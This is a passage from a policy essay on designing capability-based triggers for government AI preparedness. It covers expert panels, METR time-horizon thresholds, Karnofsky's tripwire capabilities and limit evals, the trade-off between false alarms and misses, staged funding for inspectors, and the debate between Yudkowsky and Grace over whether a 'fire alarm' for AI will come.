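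The organisers can remove any lag caused by outdated information by showing the panel the latest trials just before each round. They then have to measure the lag again, because the old correction would adjust the ratings for news the panel has already taken into account. They can check whether the briefing worked by including one task that AI has already done, as the 2022 survey did with poker. If most of the panel rates that task as unsolved, the organisers should brief the experts again before using any of their ratings.

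## Writing a trigger

Once the government has corrected for its panel's lag, it knows roughly where AI stands, but it still has to specify which rating will release the money for the inspectors. A first draft might read: "If AI becomes capable of carrying out AI research, the government will promptly expand its capacity for inspection." This is easy to agree to because it doesn't bind anyone. A minister who dislikes the expense can maintain for years that AI isn't yet capable, and the treasury can claim that waiting for next year's budget counts as acting promptly.

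A usable trigger has seven parts, and the draft is vague about four of them and silent on the other three.

| Part | First draft | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | "AI research" | Choosing the next experiment in an open-ended research project that lasts at least a month |
| Threshold | "capable" | Level 3: a supervisor would accept most of the proposals |
| Who decides | – | The panel's chair, who certifies that at least ten of the twenty experts rate AI at level 3 or above |
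| Evidence | – | A trial from the past three months, in which outside researchers judge fifty proposals from the best available system without knowing who made them |
| Action | "expand its capacity" | The treasury releases the money to train two hundred inspectors |
| Deadline | "promptly" | Sixty days after the chair's certificate |
| Review | – | Every year, and whenever the panel redraws its map of sub-problems |

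The chair certifies a fact and does not decide whether the training is good value. Ministers decided that when they signed the trigger. If the treasury also judged the evidence, it would have a reason to find it weak. The wording "at least ten of the twenty" also determines in advance what happens if the panel splits evenly between levels 2 and 3.

Two more clauses are worth adding. The first treats the condition as met if the chair hasn't ruled within thirty days of a round, so nobody can stop the trigger by postponing a meeting. The second prevents a review from raising the threshold in the same round in which AI reaches it. To test the wording, the government can give two officials the draft and the records of an old round and ask each whether the trigger would have fired. If they disagree, one of the seven parts is still vague.

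### Which capabilities deserve a commitment

The inspectors' trigger starts work that takes two years. An if-then commitment is stricter, because the work has to be finished by the time the capability arrives. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes that if a model could coach a novice through building a weapon, its developer should not release it, or even store it, until it has safeguards against both misuse and theft. Anyone who makes this promise therefore also needs an earlier trigger, to start building the safeguards in time.

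By 2024, three leading developers had published policies of this kind, with little explanation of how they had chosen the capabilities. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed five criteria for choosing them. There must be a plausible account of how a widely available model with the capability would harm society. Reducing the risk must require difficult safeguards, since a developer can adopt easy ones straight away without a commitment. Without those safeguards, there must be a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The description of the capability must be clear enough to guide the design of a test, and the capability must be one that might emerge fairly soon.

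The damage criterion rules out some capabilities that sound alarming. A model that is very good at fraud could cause heavy losses at first, but banks would probably respond with better detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the total grew large enough to qualify. Karnofsky was left with six candidates:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
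- raising several moderately funded state weapons programmes to the level of a well-funded team of top experts in 2023
- raising a moderately funded state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- dramatically speeding up the discovery of valuable new software vulnerabilities, or of ways to exploit them
- making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper for each person persuaded
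- doing all the work of a top AI company's research teams at a similar cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress compared with 2022–2024

He thought the case for the two cyber capabilities was probably weaker than for some of the others. Persuasion raises a different problem. If developers ban political uses of a very persuasive model, people who ignore the ban gain an advantage, so the best safeguard might be to let everyone use it.

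Karnofsky drew up the list from conversations with AI companies, government AI safety institutes and specialists, and from rough estimates of damage. Nobody had yet published a detailed analysis of any of the threats, so the dollar thresholds look more exact than the reasoning behind the list. Three of the six descriptions also use the word "dramatically". Karnofsky gave illustrative numbers but left the final choice to whoever makes the commitment, and that choice can determine whether the commitment applies. In November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace. If the historical pace is close to that of 2022–2024, a commitment that defined "dramatic" as 1.5 times would already have applied to Anthropic, but one that defined it as three times would not.

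### The hardest test anyone could run

Having novices try to make a weapon with a model's help would settle whether the model can guide them to one, but nobody can allow that experiment. Karnofsky instead proposes a limit eval, the hardest test of a capability that someone could in principle run within a year or so. To test weapons guidance, novices would attempt harmless laboratory tasks as difficult as the hardest steps in making the weapon, and a control group would attempt them without the model. For cyber operations, specialists from the equivalent of a middling state programme would use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to it. For persuasion, campaign professionals would try to change votes for less than the known cost per vote, in a randomised experiment with volunteers.

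One precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information.

Karnofsky argued that when a model passes a limit eval, the developer should assume the dangerous capability may well be present and act accordingly. The model may still lack the capability, because a controlled test differs from the outside world, but no practical test is left that could show this. Designers can also work backwards from the limit eval to cheaper, easier tests of the abilities a model would need to pass it, such as answering written questions about laboratory methods. A model that fails one of these tests is unlikely to pass the limit eval.

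Passing the easy test proves much less. o3 did well on the written virology test, but AI did not measurably help the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. That trial came close to being a limit eval, and such evals can be slow. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, about half as long as time horizons were taking to double by late 2026. If a trigger depends on such a test, its lead time has to include the time the test takes.

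A planner can check whether the feared capability would be dangerous before building a test for it. Karnofsky described experiments in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI and advises novices by text message. If the novices fail even with the expert's help, a model as good as that expert may not be the right thing to guard against. If they succeed, the messages show which steps they needed help with, and designers can turn those exchanges into quick automated questions.

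A well-designed test can also give a false result. A model may appear to lack a capability because the testers gave it poor prompts or too few tools, so the trigger should require testers who are experienced at getting the best out of models and have enough time to do so. A model can also seem more capable than it is if it has memorised similar tasks from its training data. Keeping the questions and answers off the public internet reduces that risk.

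### Signposts for armies and dams

Planners in defence and water management wrote conditions like these long before anyone wrote them for AI. RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning mainly to help the US Army plan for the medium and long term, according to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* sets out the method's five steps. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that are both essential to it and liable to fail. They choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption is becoming more likely to fail. They then plan shaping actions, which help the assumption to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

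One Army plan assumed that the Army would keep a leading role in keeping the world stable. That assumption would fail if the United Nations took over the role, so a UN intervention in place of an American one was a possible signpost. But one such intervention would prove little, and even three in the next four conflicts would not settle the question. RAND's planners concluded that someone would have to weigh the evidence for and against. They also wanted signposts that an opponent would find hard to fake. For AI, this is a reason not to let a developer choose the prompts and tools for a test whose result could delay its own product.

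The government might base its plan for AI on the assumption that people will choose the experiments at AI companies for the next five years. The rating for progress on choosing experiments is then a signpost, and it becomes a trigger when the government attaches an action to a particular level.

Water planners make the same distinction in adaptive policy pathways, a method of arranging actions in sequence and moving to the next when conditions require it. The agreed trigger has to come before the threshold at which damage occurs, to leave time to change course. Auckland Council, which uses the method to plan for sea-level rise, illustrates this with the frequency of flooding.

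The Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam between the Wadden Sea and Lake IJssel in the Netherlands, is a harder case. National rules require it to withstand any storm less extreme than one expected once in 10,000 years, and an official assessment found that it fell short. How much stronger to make it depends on how fast the sea will rise and whether storm surges will become more intense, and nobody knows either. Engineers could build for the worst case immediately, or they could build an adaptive design and strengthen it if the sea rises quickly. *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) uses the adaptive design as its test case. Its example of a signpost is the average rate of sea-level rise over ten years, with a trigger at 10 millimetres a year.

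The difficulty is that the measurement is noisy. Extreme floods are so rare that a few bad years may be chance, and by the time the record is long enough to be sure, the dam may be too weak. Raso and colleagues therefore calculate two probabilities for every possible trigger value $S_T$, where $S$ is the measured signpost:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = P(S \geq S_T \mid \text{conditions unchanged})$$

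$$P(\text{miss}) = P(S < S_T \mid \text{action needed})$$

The same calculation works for AI. Suppose a time horizon of 6 hours is harmless, one of 24 hours calls for action, and the measurement is about as noisy as the one that surprised Cotra in March 2026, which had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, three possible triggers perform as follows. The last column multiplies the probability of each mistake by its cost in an illustration by Raso and colleagues, $1 million for needless action and $2 million for a miss.

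| Trigger | False alarm | Miss | Sum of the two expected costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 26% | 6% | $0.39 million |
| 12 hours | 14% | 14% | $0.42 million |
| 16 hours | 6% | 26% | $0.59 million |

Moving the trigger reduces one error but increases the other, while a better signpost reduces both. If METR could halve the noise, each error at 12 hours would fall from 14% to under 2%. Raso and colleagues therefore treat the choice of signpost as mainly technical and the choice of trigger value as partly political, because the people harmed by a false alarm are often not those harmed by a miss. If no value keeps both errors acceptably low, they suggest finding a better signpost, or giving up on the trigger and building something that will work either way.

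### One lead time before the danger

A threshold also has to leave enough time to prepare. A secure laboratory for testing AI models, for example, takes 18 months to build and staff. The panel meets every six months and the cabinet takes three months to decide, so the laboratory could open as late as 27 months after AI crosses the threshold. The threshold must therefore be a level that AI will reach at least 27 months before it reaches the dangerous one.

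If time horizons double every $d$ months, the horizon $T$ months before it reaches a dangerous level $H$ is

$$h = H \times 2^{-T/d}$$

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 7.5 times in 27 months. If the laboratory has to be open when the horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of working time, then the horizon 27 months earlier would be 53 minutes.

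The next table repeats the calculation for other doubling times that METR has reported, and adds the date when a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would reach 160 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 27 months | Threshold | 160 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | 9.3 | 15 minutes | July 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 7.5 | 53 minutes | August 2027 |
| 4.3 months | 6.3 | 2 hours | October 2027 |
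| 7 months | 3.9 | 11 hours | May 2028 |

AI's time horizon passed 53 minutes around March 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the leading model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 60 minutes, with a range of 32 to 106. A government that had used the 7-month doubling time METR published that March would have waited for a horizon of 11 hours, which models reached in early 2026. If the government started building in November 2026, with no new survey or other delay, the laboratory would open in May 2028. That is just in time if horizons double every 7 months, and about nine months late if they double every 3.6 months.

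The 160 hours is an assumption, and nobody has shown that such a laboratory becomes necessary at a month-long horizon. If the right figure is 1,600 hours, the threshold rises tenfold to just under 9 hours. This delays the whole timetable by only a year, because at this pace the horizon grows tenfold every year.

The growth rate matters more and is also unsettled. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from one hour in March 2025, they would have reached about 47 hours by November 2026, not 27. Changes to the tasks may explain some of the difference.

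Those changes are a problem for anyone who writes a number of hours into a trigger. In January 2026 METR increased its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. A trigger set at three hours would have fired because of the new tasks, with no change in the model. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made growth since 2023 look faster. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The new set did make the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the error range fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and by November it had added still longer tasks. A trigger should therefore specify the version of the task set and who will convert the threshold when METR replaces the set.

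*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift the date of reaching a given horizon by a little over four months. The error cancels if the government also defines the dangerous level on METR's scale, but not if "160 hours" means a month of real work at an AI company, where Naam found far shorter horizons than the benchmarks imply, and much slower growth between June and October 2026.

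The formula also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Fithian found that for tasks that take a person between about 2 and 30 minutes, the difficulty for AI hardly rises with the task's length, while outside that range it rises fairly steadily. The formula is therefore reasonable for a threshold of 53 minutes, which is just above the range, but less so for one of 15 minutes, where a small improvement in a model can raise its horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

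A government can raise its threshold by shortening the lead time. If the panel met every three months instead of six, the threshold for the laboratory would rise from 53 minutes to 94. The government would then have better evidence that the danger was real before it spent anything.

Described levels have no doubling time, but the panel's record shows how long AI has taken to rise from one level to the next. If each rise has taken about 18 months, then at that pace AI would rise one and a half levels in a lead time of 27 months. The government can't set a trigger at half a level, so it should place the trigger two levels below the dangerous one.

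### How likely is likely enough?

The timing rule treats the dangerous capability as certain to arrive. A planner who is unsure needs a second rule, for deciding how high the probability has to be before preparation is worth its cost. If preparing costs $C$, the loss without preparation would be $L$, and preparation averts a share $e$ of that loss, then preparing saves $peL$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of the loss. It is worth doing if this exceeds the cost, which means

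$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

Suppose the laboratory costs $10 million and would avert 5% of the loss from a $1 billion accident. If the accident has probability $p$, the laboratory would save $p$ times $50 million on average, so the government should build it if $p$ is above 20%.

This $p$ is the chance of the loss, whereas experts on AI will usually estimate the chance of the capability. If they give a 60% chance that the capability arrives, and security officials think it would lead to the accident in one case out of three, then $p$ is 20%. A panel chosen to rate AI progress is probably the wrong group to ask for the second number.

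The rule as written compares preparing now with never preparing, but a government whose panel meets again in six months can also wait until then to decide. If it waits, the laboratory will be ready in 27 months at the earliest, so the panel should estimate the chance of the capability arriving within that time. If the chance is tiny, waiting adds almost no risk and may spare the government the whole expense. Counting the full 27 months slightly favours starting now, because the laboratory would be unfinished either way if the capability arrived within a few months.

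The share averted is the least certain input. If the laboratory averts 10% of the loss, $p$ needs to exceed only 10%, but if it averts 1%, no probability is high enough. Experts also gave low probabilities to several results in mathematics and question answering that AI soon achieved. If a government's own panel has a record of such errors on a sub-problem, the government might reasonably act when the panel gives a probability of 10%, even if the formula gives a threshold of 20%.

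If the loss is $100 billion, the larger of Karnofsky's two figures, the same $10 million laboratory would be worth building at a probability of 0.2%. A trigger would add little there, since almost anyone would already put the probability higher. But if the safeguard is delaying a model's release, which costs $2 billion and also averts 5% of the loss, the probability has to exceed 40%, and people will disagree about whether it does. This is why Karnofsky limited his commitments to risks that need costly safeguards.

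### Several ratings in one condition

A dangerous capability usually depends on several sub-problems, so the trigger may need to combine their ratings. Requiring more of the sub-problems to be rated as solved makes false alarms less likely but misses more likely. The next table assumes that each rating has a 10% chance of showing an unsolved sub-problem as solved and a 20% chance of showing a solved one as unsolved, and that these errors are independent. It gives the chance of a false alarm when all the sub-problems are unsolved and the chance of a miss when all of them are solved.

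| The trigger fires when | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen rating reaches the level | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of five does | 41% | 0.03% |
| Any two of five do | 8% | 0.7% |
| Any two of three do | 3% | 10% |
| All of three do | 0.1% | 49% |

"Any two of five" looks excellent here, with fewer errors of both kinds than a single rating. "All of three" almost never gives a false alarm, but misses about half the time, because one mistaken rating is enough to block it.

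Real ratings will do worse, because their errors are not independent. The same twenty people rate all the sub-problems, and they may all have missed the same new model. If the whole panel has a one in ten chance of being out of date, no way of combining its ratings can bring the chance of a miss below 10%. Overlapping items have a similar effect, since a single advance can satisfy an "any two" condition. A condition based on different kinds of evidence is safer than one based on five answers from the same panel.

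AI also solves sub-problems at different times, so an "any two of five" trigger will fire when the two easiest are solved, perhaps years before the others. That may suit a government planning cheap early work, but it is a poor reason to halt a product. An "all of three" trigger is appropriate when the capability requires all three and the action is expensive. It fails if developers find a way round one of them, as they did with record-keeping in the earlier example.

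A trigger can also combine time horizons and ratings. Models are progressing quickly on METR's tasks with checkable answers, but Newsroom America reported that those METR tested in November were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed no evaluations that METR's staff found useful. A trigger that requires both a long horizon and a high rating for choosing experiments would not fire until research judgement caught up, while one that requires either would already have fired on coding alone. The government could use the looser condition to begin planning the laboratory and the stricter one to make inspections compulsory.

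False alarms also accumulate over repeated rounds. If errors are independent between rounds, a trigger with an 8% chance of a false alarm in each round has a 57% chance of at least one over ten rounds. Requiring the same result twice in a row would reduce this risk, but it would add six months to the lead time. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the threshold for the laboratory would then have to fall from 53 minutes to 17.

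## Deciding which preparation should wait for a trigger

When a trigger fires, the government can order buildings and computers the same week, but it will struggle to find two hundred experienced inspectors, because hardly anyone has ever audited an AI system that does AI research. Field-building, which means recruiting, training and funding people to work on a problem, takes years. A government that leaves all of it until the trigger fires may have money for inspectors but nobody to teach them. But if it starts every preparation now, it will pay for some that turn out to be the wrong ones.

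### Why money doesn't produce people quickly

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR could raise the money it needed but could not find enough people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider interview. METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000.

The whole field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people worked on AI safety, 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. The same author estimated 400 for 2022. Both figures are rough because they come from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and guesswork. One reader calculated from past revisions that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher.

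The number of technical staff has been growing by about 21% a year, so it doubles every 3.6 years, while METR's time horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months. Staff numbers and time horizons aren't measured in comparable units, but a planner shouldn't expect the supply of trained people to catch up by itself.

A typical research fellowship lasts three months. Employers told MATS Research, which runs one, that this is often too short to show whether someone can work independently. A doctorate takes three to six years. Experienced people have quicker routes, such as the Anthropic Residency, which takes established technical leaders for six weeks to six months. But cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) notes that programmes run once or twice a year and accept applications only briefly. Someone who learns of the need just after a deadline may wait a year to begin.

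The shortage of supervisors causes the longest delays. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations hire people who need little supervision, and promising beginners struggle to get in. Universities could train more people, but Frazier (2026) warned in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that AI companies are drawing professors and students away from academia.

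The same shortage could double the time the government needs. Suppose it has 10 people able to train inspectors, each of whom can take 5 trainees through the two-year course. The first course produces 50 graduates. If 25 of them become trainers and the other 25 work as inspectors, the next course has 35 trainers and produces 175 graduates, so the government has 200 working inspectors after four years. To train all 200 in two years, it would need 40 trainers on the day the trigger fires.

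### Ord on which work to do early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked the general question of which kinds of work against existential risks are worth more when done early and which when done late. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.

Ord's reason for waiting was that people are near-sighted about which work will matter. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, then learn that another kind mattered more, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. A person who starts later knows more about the danger and wastes less effort. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

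Three kinds of work are worth more when done early. Course setting means finding out whether current efforts are heading in the right direction, and the sooner it happens, the more wasted effort it prevents. Self-improvement means gaining lasting skills, influence or efficiency, for example by taking a degree at the start of a career. Growth means using today's work to produce more work later, for example by persuading others to join. Ord thought that an early hour spent on growth could produce a hundred hours later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast might lose its values or collapse.

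He was less sure about serial depth, the number of stages that must happen in sequence. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research may be similar. That is a reason to start early, but the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years early.

Ord did not rule out early research on specific dangers, but he valued it mainly for its effects on later work. Such research can show whether a danger is credible, win academic respect for the subject, and give donors something concrete to support.

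His advice depended on having plenty of time. The surveys he used put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, so he recommended course setting, self-improvement and growth for the coming decade and more direct work afterwards. That decade has passed. A field that grows by 21% a year becomes about ten times larger in twelve years, but only 46% larger in two. If AI could automate research within a few years, recruiting people who will recruit others is a much worse use of time than it was in 2014.

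Planning only for present needs is a problem even over two years. MATS Research's interviewees expected that within two to five years employers would want fewer juniors to do technical tasks and more people who can judge and direct the work of AI. An inspector who spends two years learning to write auditing software might graduate just as AI becomes better at writing it. A course on judging evidence and understanding how AI companies work is a safer choice.

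### Extra weight for an early danger

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do more direct work early than Ord had suggested. Only the people working now can prepare for a danger that comes soon, while a later danger will have many more people working on it. If extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns, today's work makes the most difference on the dangers that few others will have time to work on.

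When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Going from ten researcher-years to a hundred then helps about as much as going from a hundred to a thousand. One more researcher-year adds a chance proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is the total work that people will do before they need the solution. He compared AI that arrives soon ($S$, within 20 years) with AI that arrives later ($L$, 20 to 70 years away):

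$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here $v$ is the value of a little extra work now, $p$ is the probability of the scenario, and $n$ is how relevant today's work would be to it. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to estimate the three ratios, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. His colleagues thought early AI less than a quarter as likely as later AI, but by these estimates work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable.

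This version assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do. A second version assumes that both fields grow exponentially and that today's work makes them permanently larger. The result then depends on $p$ and on how much work people have already done on each problem. The medians give 0.66, which means work on the later scenario is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two versions.

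The estimates varied so much that 3.3 means little by itself. In the first version, multiplying the lowest answers for each ratio gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that one person's estimates could favour the early scenario and another's the later one. He concluded that the two were of similar value, within a few orders of magnitude, and only weakly recommended more attention to early AI.

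The government could use its own figures for the inspectors. Suppose it gives a 20% chance that AI will do research unaided within two years and an 80% chance that this will happen later. Its staff can put 50 person-years into preparing for the early case and 500 into preparing for the later one. If today's work is equally relevant to both, an extra person-year on the early case is worth $0.25 \times 10 = 2.5$ times as much as one on the later case. That extra time might go into a short emergency course for people who already audit banks or nuclear plants, which would be a poor substitute for the full course but far better than nothing.

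Cotton-Barratt suspected that people neglect early scenarios partly because they dislike looking silly. If a danger with a 1% chance doesn't arrive, everyone will later feel that the chance was zero and the work was wasted. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, also favours spending more now, and gives the FTX Foundation as an example of a funder with a crucial role. The cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation collapsed in November 2022, which shows that money saved for later may not be there when it is needed.

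### Now, on a trigger, or late

Planners can sort their preparations by comparing how long each one takes with how much warning a trigger can give. They also need to estimate how much of the work would be useless if AI developed differently than they expect. The table shows both for the inspectors.

| Start | Preparation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Train forty trainers | The main course depends on them, and their skills suit many kinds of AI |
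| Now | Pass a law that lets inspectors into AI companies | It costs little, takes long and will be useful in nearly every case |
| Now | Run the expert panel and its trials | They tell the government what else to prepare |
| On a trigger | Train two hundred inspectors | It is expensive, and a good trigger can give two years' warning |
| On a trigger | Make inspections compulsory | It burdens companies, and with the law in place it takes only weeks |
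| Late | Write tests for a particular model | Nobody knows the model's weaknesses before it exists |
| Late | Decide which companies to inspect first | The leading companies may change |

A preparation also belongs in the first group if AI has already passed its trigger, as it probably has for the secure laboratory.

Work in the last group has to be done quickly, so the staff need practice. The trainers could write tests for today's models, even though the tests will soon be obsolete. They would learn how long writing them takes and what information they need from the developer.

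### A trigger in three stages

If the government divides its preparation into stages, it can take a cheap step on a weak signal and save the expensive steps for stronger signals. Suppose the trainers are ready and the government agrees to the following stages. The last column gives the chance that AI reaches each signal within five years.

| Signal | Action | Cost | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel rates choosing experiments at level 2 | Recruit and vet trainees, and reserve classrooms | $3 million | 60% |
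| The panel rates it at level 3 | Train two hundred inspectors | $60 million | 30% |
| In an outside trial, AI completes a month-long research project unaided | Make inspections compulsory | $300 million | 15% |

The expected cost is

$$0.6 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 60 + 0.15 \times 300 = 64.8$$

or about $65 million. Doing everything immediately would cost $363 million, and doing everything at the weakest signal would cost $218 million on average. Waiting for the strongest signal would cost only $54 million on average, but the inspectors would be at least two years late.

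Preparing in stages therefore costs about $10 million more than waiting, and all of the extra money is spent in cases where the strongest signal never comes. That signal has a 15% chance of coming, so the extra spending is worthwhile if having inspectors on time would prevent more than about $69 million of harm when it does. Three out of four times that the first stage is triggered would be false alarms, but each would cost only $3 million.

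The scheme fails if the signals arrive too close together. If AI goes from level 1 to level 3 between two rounds, the government will have no trainees ready when the course should begin. Each signal should therefore also start any earlier stages that haven't begun, and the government should check that the usual gap between signals is longer than the work planned for that gap will take.

### Will anything ever count as a fire alarm?

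Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people waiting for a clear sign of advanced AI will never get one. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, no one reacted.

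Yudkowsky thought that the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. It does this even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. He argued that AI will produce plenty of smoke but no alarm, and that waiting for one is a mistake, for five reasons:

1. A distant danger still calls for planning today. If we knew that aliens would land in thirty years, we would not ignore them until the twenty-ninth. Someone who says that it is too early to act should have "a worked table of timed responses", and someone without one is probably procrastinating.
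2. Even leading experts can think a technology distant just before it arrives. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.
3. The most advanced project determines when a technology arrives, and most experts don't know what that project knows.
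4. Researchers judge a task by how hard it is with today's tools. In 2017 a student could do in a week what had taken the whole field's effort about five years before.
5. Confident statements that AI is far away often have no model of progress behind them. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous researchers for the least impressive thing that they were sure AI would not do within two years. There was silence, and then two of them offered tentative answers.

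He concluded that any sign short of the technology itself would be open to argument. After a computer beat the world chess champion, for instance, people could say that chess had turned out to be easier than they thought. He had also noticed that people who planned to donate to MIRI "next year" often had the same plan a year later.

Wright and Fermi are memorable because they were wrong, and Yudkowsky did not count the experts who said that something was fifty years away and were right. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the essay also objected that someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the last one. Experts can therefore be rational to expect a long wait shortly before the event, but the planner still gets no warning. Ratings of sub-problems are useful only if AI is less like the die, so that solving some of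 them brings the rest nearer.

### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, agreed with about half of this but thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood how people escape from danger. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed even though an alarm was also ringing. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thought people usually respond to danger gradually. One person mentions a smell, another goes to look, and concern grows or fades as they talk. Scientists came to worry about the ozone layer and genetic engineering in much this way, without any single event that convinced everyone.

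Each of them looks partly right so far. As Yudkowsky expected, people still disagree about how close AI is to doing everything else, even though it now holds long conversations and proves new theorems. But concern has become respectable without an alarm. By July 2026, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development.

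Grace also pointed out that people build fire alarms. A student leaves a dormitory when the bell rings because the university requires it, and a dean wrote that rule calmly, long before any fire. Grace suggested doing the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks in advance, persuading people with authority to agree on what to do when each one is reached, and publishing how far away each one is. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that people obey alarms because they have practised since childhood.

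The inspectors' trigger is an alarm of this kind, and it meets Yudkowsky's demand for a table of timed responses. The treasury official who releases the money is following a rule, so doesn't have to look frightened. This removes most of the social difficulty on the day the trigger fires, but ministers still have to sign it beforehand, when they may fear looking foolish. Signing it is easier than spending $60 million, especially if the first stage costs only $3 million.

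A written trigger does less to address Yudkowsky's other reasons. Experts have often underestimated AI's progress on intellectual tasks, and they may still rate it too low. A panel also can't rate a model it doesn't know exists, and Yudkowsky thought there was a significant chance that outsiders would see little until a secret project had succeeded. Access to unreleased models would reduce that risk. If the government can't get access, it has another reason to start the cheap, slow work now.

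The organisers could also borrow a question from the essay, asking each expert in every round for the least impressive thing they are sure AI won't do within two years. They could treat a wrong answer as a warning about that expert's other ratings. Yudkowsky also told people who planned to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising and publishing the best plan they could. If the government did this, it would at least know what it would do if the trigger fired tomorrow.

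### When opinion changes within a year

Programmes that run for several years have to withstand changes in opinion that last a few months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said that one of his videos may have been the worst-timed thing he had ever published. He had set out to explain why experts had come to expect advanced AI later than before, but opinion had reversed by the time he finished. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

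The underlying progress was much steadier. Wiblin cited Epoch AI's index, which combines about 40 benchmarks. By that measure, AI advanced at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster from September 2024 onwards. It did not slow during the pessimism of late 2025. GPT-5, which the public considered a flop, was exactly on the trend.

But the change of opinion had some basis. Wiblin suggested that the chance of a mistake at each step had finally become low enough for people to hand over whole projects. Suppose a project has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such projects, and one that gets each step right 99.7% of the time finishes 74%. A small gain in reliability can therefore make an irritating tool useful. A planner who followed only the steady index would have missed this, so the panel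 also needs trials on whole projects.

Stopping and restarting a programme delays it by longer than the pause itself. Suppose the government had begun its two-year course in January 2025, cancelled it amid the pessimism of October and started again in January 2026. The first trainees would have left for other jobs, so the three-month pause would have delayed the inspectors' graduation by a year, from January 2027 to January 2028, and wasted about $22 million of the $60 million. Sudden enthusiasm can also do damage, if the government enrols more trainees than its trainers can teach.

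The government can protect the course by setting aside all the money for it when it starts, so that nobody has to defend it in each year's budget. It should also make stopping the course harder than starting it. The course might start when the panel rates AI at level 3, but stop only if the panel rates AI below level 2 in two consecutive rounds that use the same wording. A single pessimistic round, or a few stricter panel members, would then not end the course.

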